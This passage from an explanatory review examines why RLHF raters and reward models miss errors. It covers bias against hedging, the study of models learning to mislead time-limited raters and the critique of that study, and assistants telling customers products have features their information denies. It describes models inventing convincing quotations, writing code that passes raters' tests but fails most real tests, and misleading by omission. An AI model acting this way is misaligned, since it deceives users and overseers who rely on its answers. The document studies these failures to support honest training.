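Crowdworkers reported about three times as many errors in cautious responses as in assertive ones, while the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious responses as in the assertive ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers reported more. The complexity of a response had little effect on how many errors the crowdworkers reported.

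The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each style, judging from the percentages, and they acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. But the overall shortfall is too large to be due to sampling chance, and it occurred even though crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. At 60p per pair and a median wage of just over £13 an hour, the crowdworkers probably spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

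If raters comparing responses found errors at these rates, the effect on training could be large. With $s$ at 0.4, a true response would beat a false one 53% of the time if raters detected errors at the rate for ordinary responses (0.21), but only 45% of the time at the rate for assertive ones (0.09). If the starting model produced both equally often and $\beta$ were 0.1, the best policy would give the true response about three quarters of the time in the first case and 14% of the time in the second. These figures are only illustrative, because Hosking and colleagues collected scores and error marks, not choices between a true and a false response.

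Their quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although better responses may simply sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But crowdworkers also marked the errors in that experiment, and they probably counted some inaccurate responses as accurate, which would make errors seem to affect the score less than they did.

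Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. It is weak evidence, because the two models differed in many other ways.

### Reward models and expressions of doubt

Later work looked for the same bias in preference data and reward models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a human bias against uncertain language in datasets used for RLHF. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which reviews this research, adds that reward models scored plain statements highest, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain that" lower, and hedged ones lowest.

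*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. The researchers added an expression of uncertainty to some answers and left others direct. Every reward model they tested scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong answers, the opposite of what a developer would want. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced the bias by adjusting the reward models, which then rewarded hedging more strongly on questions where they were uncertain.

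Instructions to raters can counter the bias against hedging. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the model ended up hedging too much. Developers could also swap the labels on comparisons that a hedged response lost, but *Relying on the Unreliable* warns that this might introduce new biases.

Hedges matter because people use them to decide what to check. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied less on hedged answers, though the same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English.

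The team also instructed GPT-4o to express its confidence when answering multiple-choice questions. About 15% of its strongly confident answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. If training removes hedges from answers that need them, users lose a warning that those answers may be wrong.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained for approval on tasks that are hard to check. They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters and now well out of date.

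In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

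The team trained the reading model with two reward models, one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and one to people's judgements of similar arguments. There weren't enough human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because their raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The rule matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched one another.

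| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Change in true accuracy | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' mistakes, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

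After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters judged its answers less accurately than chance. They also marked more wrong answers as right with complete confidence than they had before. Reduced effort can't explain this, because readers used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The model's mistakes were harder to see after training. Its earlier arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The later ones were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs became harder to read and had fewer obvious faults. One program passed every test a rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The version the model wrote before training failed the rater's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

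As a check, the team also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and raters approved far fewer wrong outputs than after training for approval. On the reading task, approvals fell partly because the arguments were unconvincing and left raters unsure. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious problems in this experiment's code, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found when they set out to build on it. In the reading task, the software cut each passage to a small fraction of its length before the model received it. According to GPT-4o, the shortened text wasn't enough to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't find the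 right answer, and the reward couldn't favour correct answers. In the critics' rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement.

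Without the passages, though, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it did in the critics' rerun of the original setup. The missing text alone therefore doesn't explain the original result, and the newer model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference. The critics had enough computing power to correct only one of the three setups, and they didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would approve the corrected model's mistakes. They also didn't fix the programming task, in which the software had cut off roughly a third of the problems.

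A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it.

The second point is reasonable, because a reward model that isn't given the evidence is a fair stand-in for a rater who can't check it. But a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold the passage from the answering model. A developer would normally supply it, and the corrected run suggests that part of the model's gain in reward would then come from answering correctly.

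The study's measurements of raters are still valid because the raters had the full passage. They show that readers with three minutes can approve most of a model's wrong answers if the model has learned to argue well. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows that models act on it.

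### Claims that stop following the model's own beliefs

None of these experiments measured honesty, since a model that argues for a wrong answer may have the wrong answer stored as true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared a model's claims with an estimate of its beliefs. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about a fact and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, $p$. They then recorded whether it told the user that the statement was true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$). Their index is

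$$\text{index} = 1 - |\text{correlation between } p \text{ and } y|$$

If the model claims what it believes, the correlation is close to 1 and the index close to 0. If its claims have nothing to do with its beliefs, the index is close to 1. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also score close to 0, so the sign of the correlation is needed to distinguish it from an honest model.

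The team tested small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had information that the product had it, information that it didn't, or, as with the tent, no information either way. The table shows how often Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters told the customer that the product had the feature.

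| What the assistant's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. That fits the results, although a probability on a multiple-choice question is only a rough measure of belief. The setting also made dishonesty unusually advantageous, because a customer is happiest to hear that the cheapest product has everything.

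Some of the misleading responses contained no false statement, so a rater who checked every sentence would find no error. For example, an investment adviser might truthfully mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. Such responses became much more common after RLHF, and the harm they did to customers' decisions nearly doubled. However, an AI judge counted these responses, and people asked to identify them and other misleading language agreed only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18).

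Researchers can also look for dishonesty inside the model, as Sparrow's team suggested. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but barely better than guessing on incorrect programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. That model may not have represented those programs as wrong, in which case there was no dishonesty to detect.

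### More time and more expertise

The most obvious remedy is to give raters more time. The passages in Wen's reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes, five times the limit. The questions are answerable, since the dataset's correct answers came from people with no time limit. Hosking's team found several times as many errors as the crowdworkers by checking carefully. But neither study varied the time while keeping the raters the same, so it is unknown how much extra time would help.

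The evidence on expertise is similar. The ten programmers knew Python and could run the code, yet they approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. The study had no novices for comparison, so it can't show how much their knowledge helped. HelpSteer3's specialists could search the web, which should have helped them catch some errors, but their agreement rate doesn't show how many they missed.

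Practice seems to help raters spot errors. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues recruited raters online to judge whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. Unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when the same pool had more experience.

### Help from another model

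The same study is the best test of AI assistance here, because it measured accuracy against carefully produced labels for 1,918 sentences. The team built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. On its own, it was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than a typical rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters.

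On those 280 sentences, the team tested nine ways of showing raters the fact-checker's output, with a separate group for each. Only one significantly improved average accuracy. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unassisted raters in the same round.

Adding the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict to its quotations made raters follow it more closely but did not make them more accurate overall. The team found out why by separating the sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. When it was right, the quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding the reasoning and verdict raised it to about 85%. When it was wrong, the quotations did no harm, but the reasoning and verdict made raters significantly less accurate than if they had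 worked alone.

The same caution applies to critiques written by a model, since a critique also argues for a conclusion. Showing raters one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" stopped them from relying too much on the AI but didn't improve their accuracy. Jain and colleagues report that earlier results were also mixed. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes critiques of code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

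A developer can also divide the work between the AI and human raters. When the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and unassisted raters decided the other 280 by majority vote, accuracy was 89.3%. With raters who saw quotations, it was 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round. In the final round, quotations no longer helped the more experienced raters, and showing them the AI's full report, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

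These raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, one at a time, which is easier than weighing a factual error against tone, length and usefulness when choosing between two long responses. Sparrow's raters also saw quotations, but these came from the model they were judging, so a separate search is a better check. Developers could collect and reward accuracy judgments separately from preferences, as Sparrow's team did with rules, so that a rater's liking for a confident answer wouldn't decide whether it counted as true.
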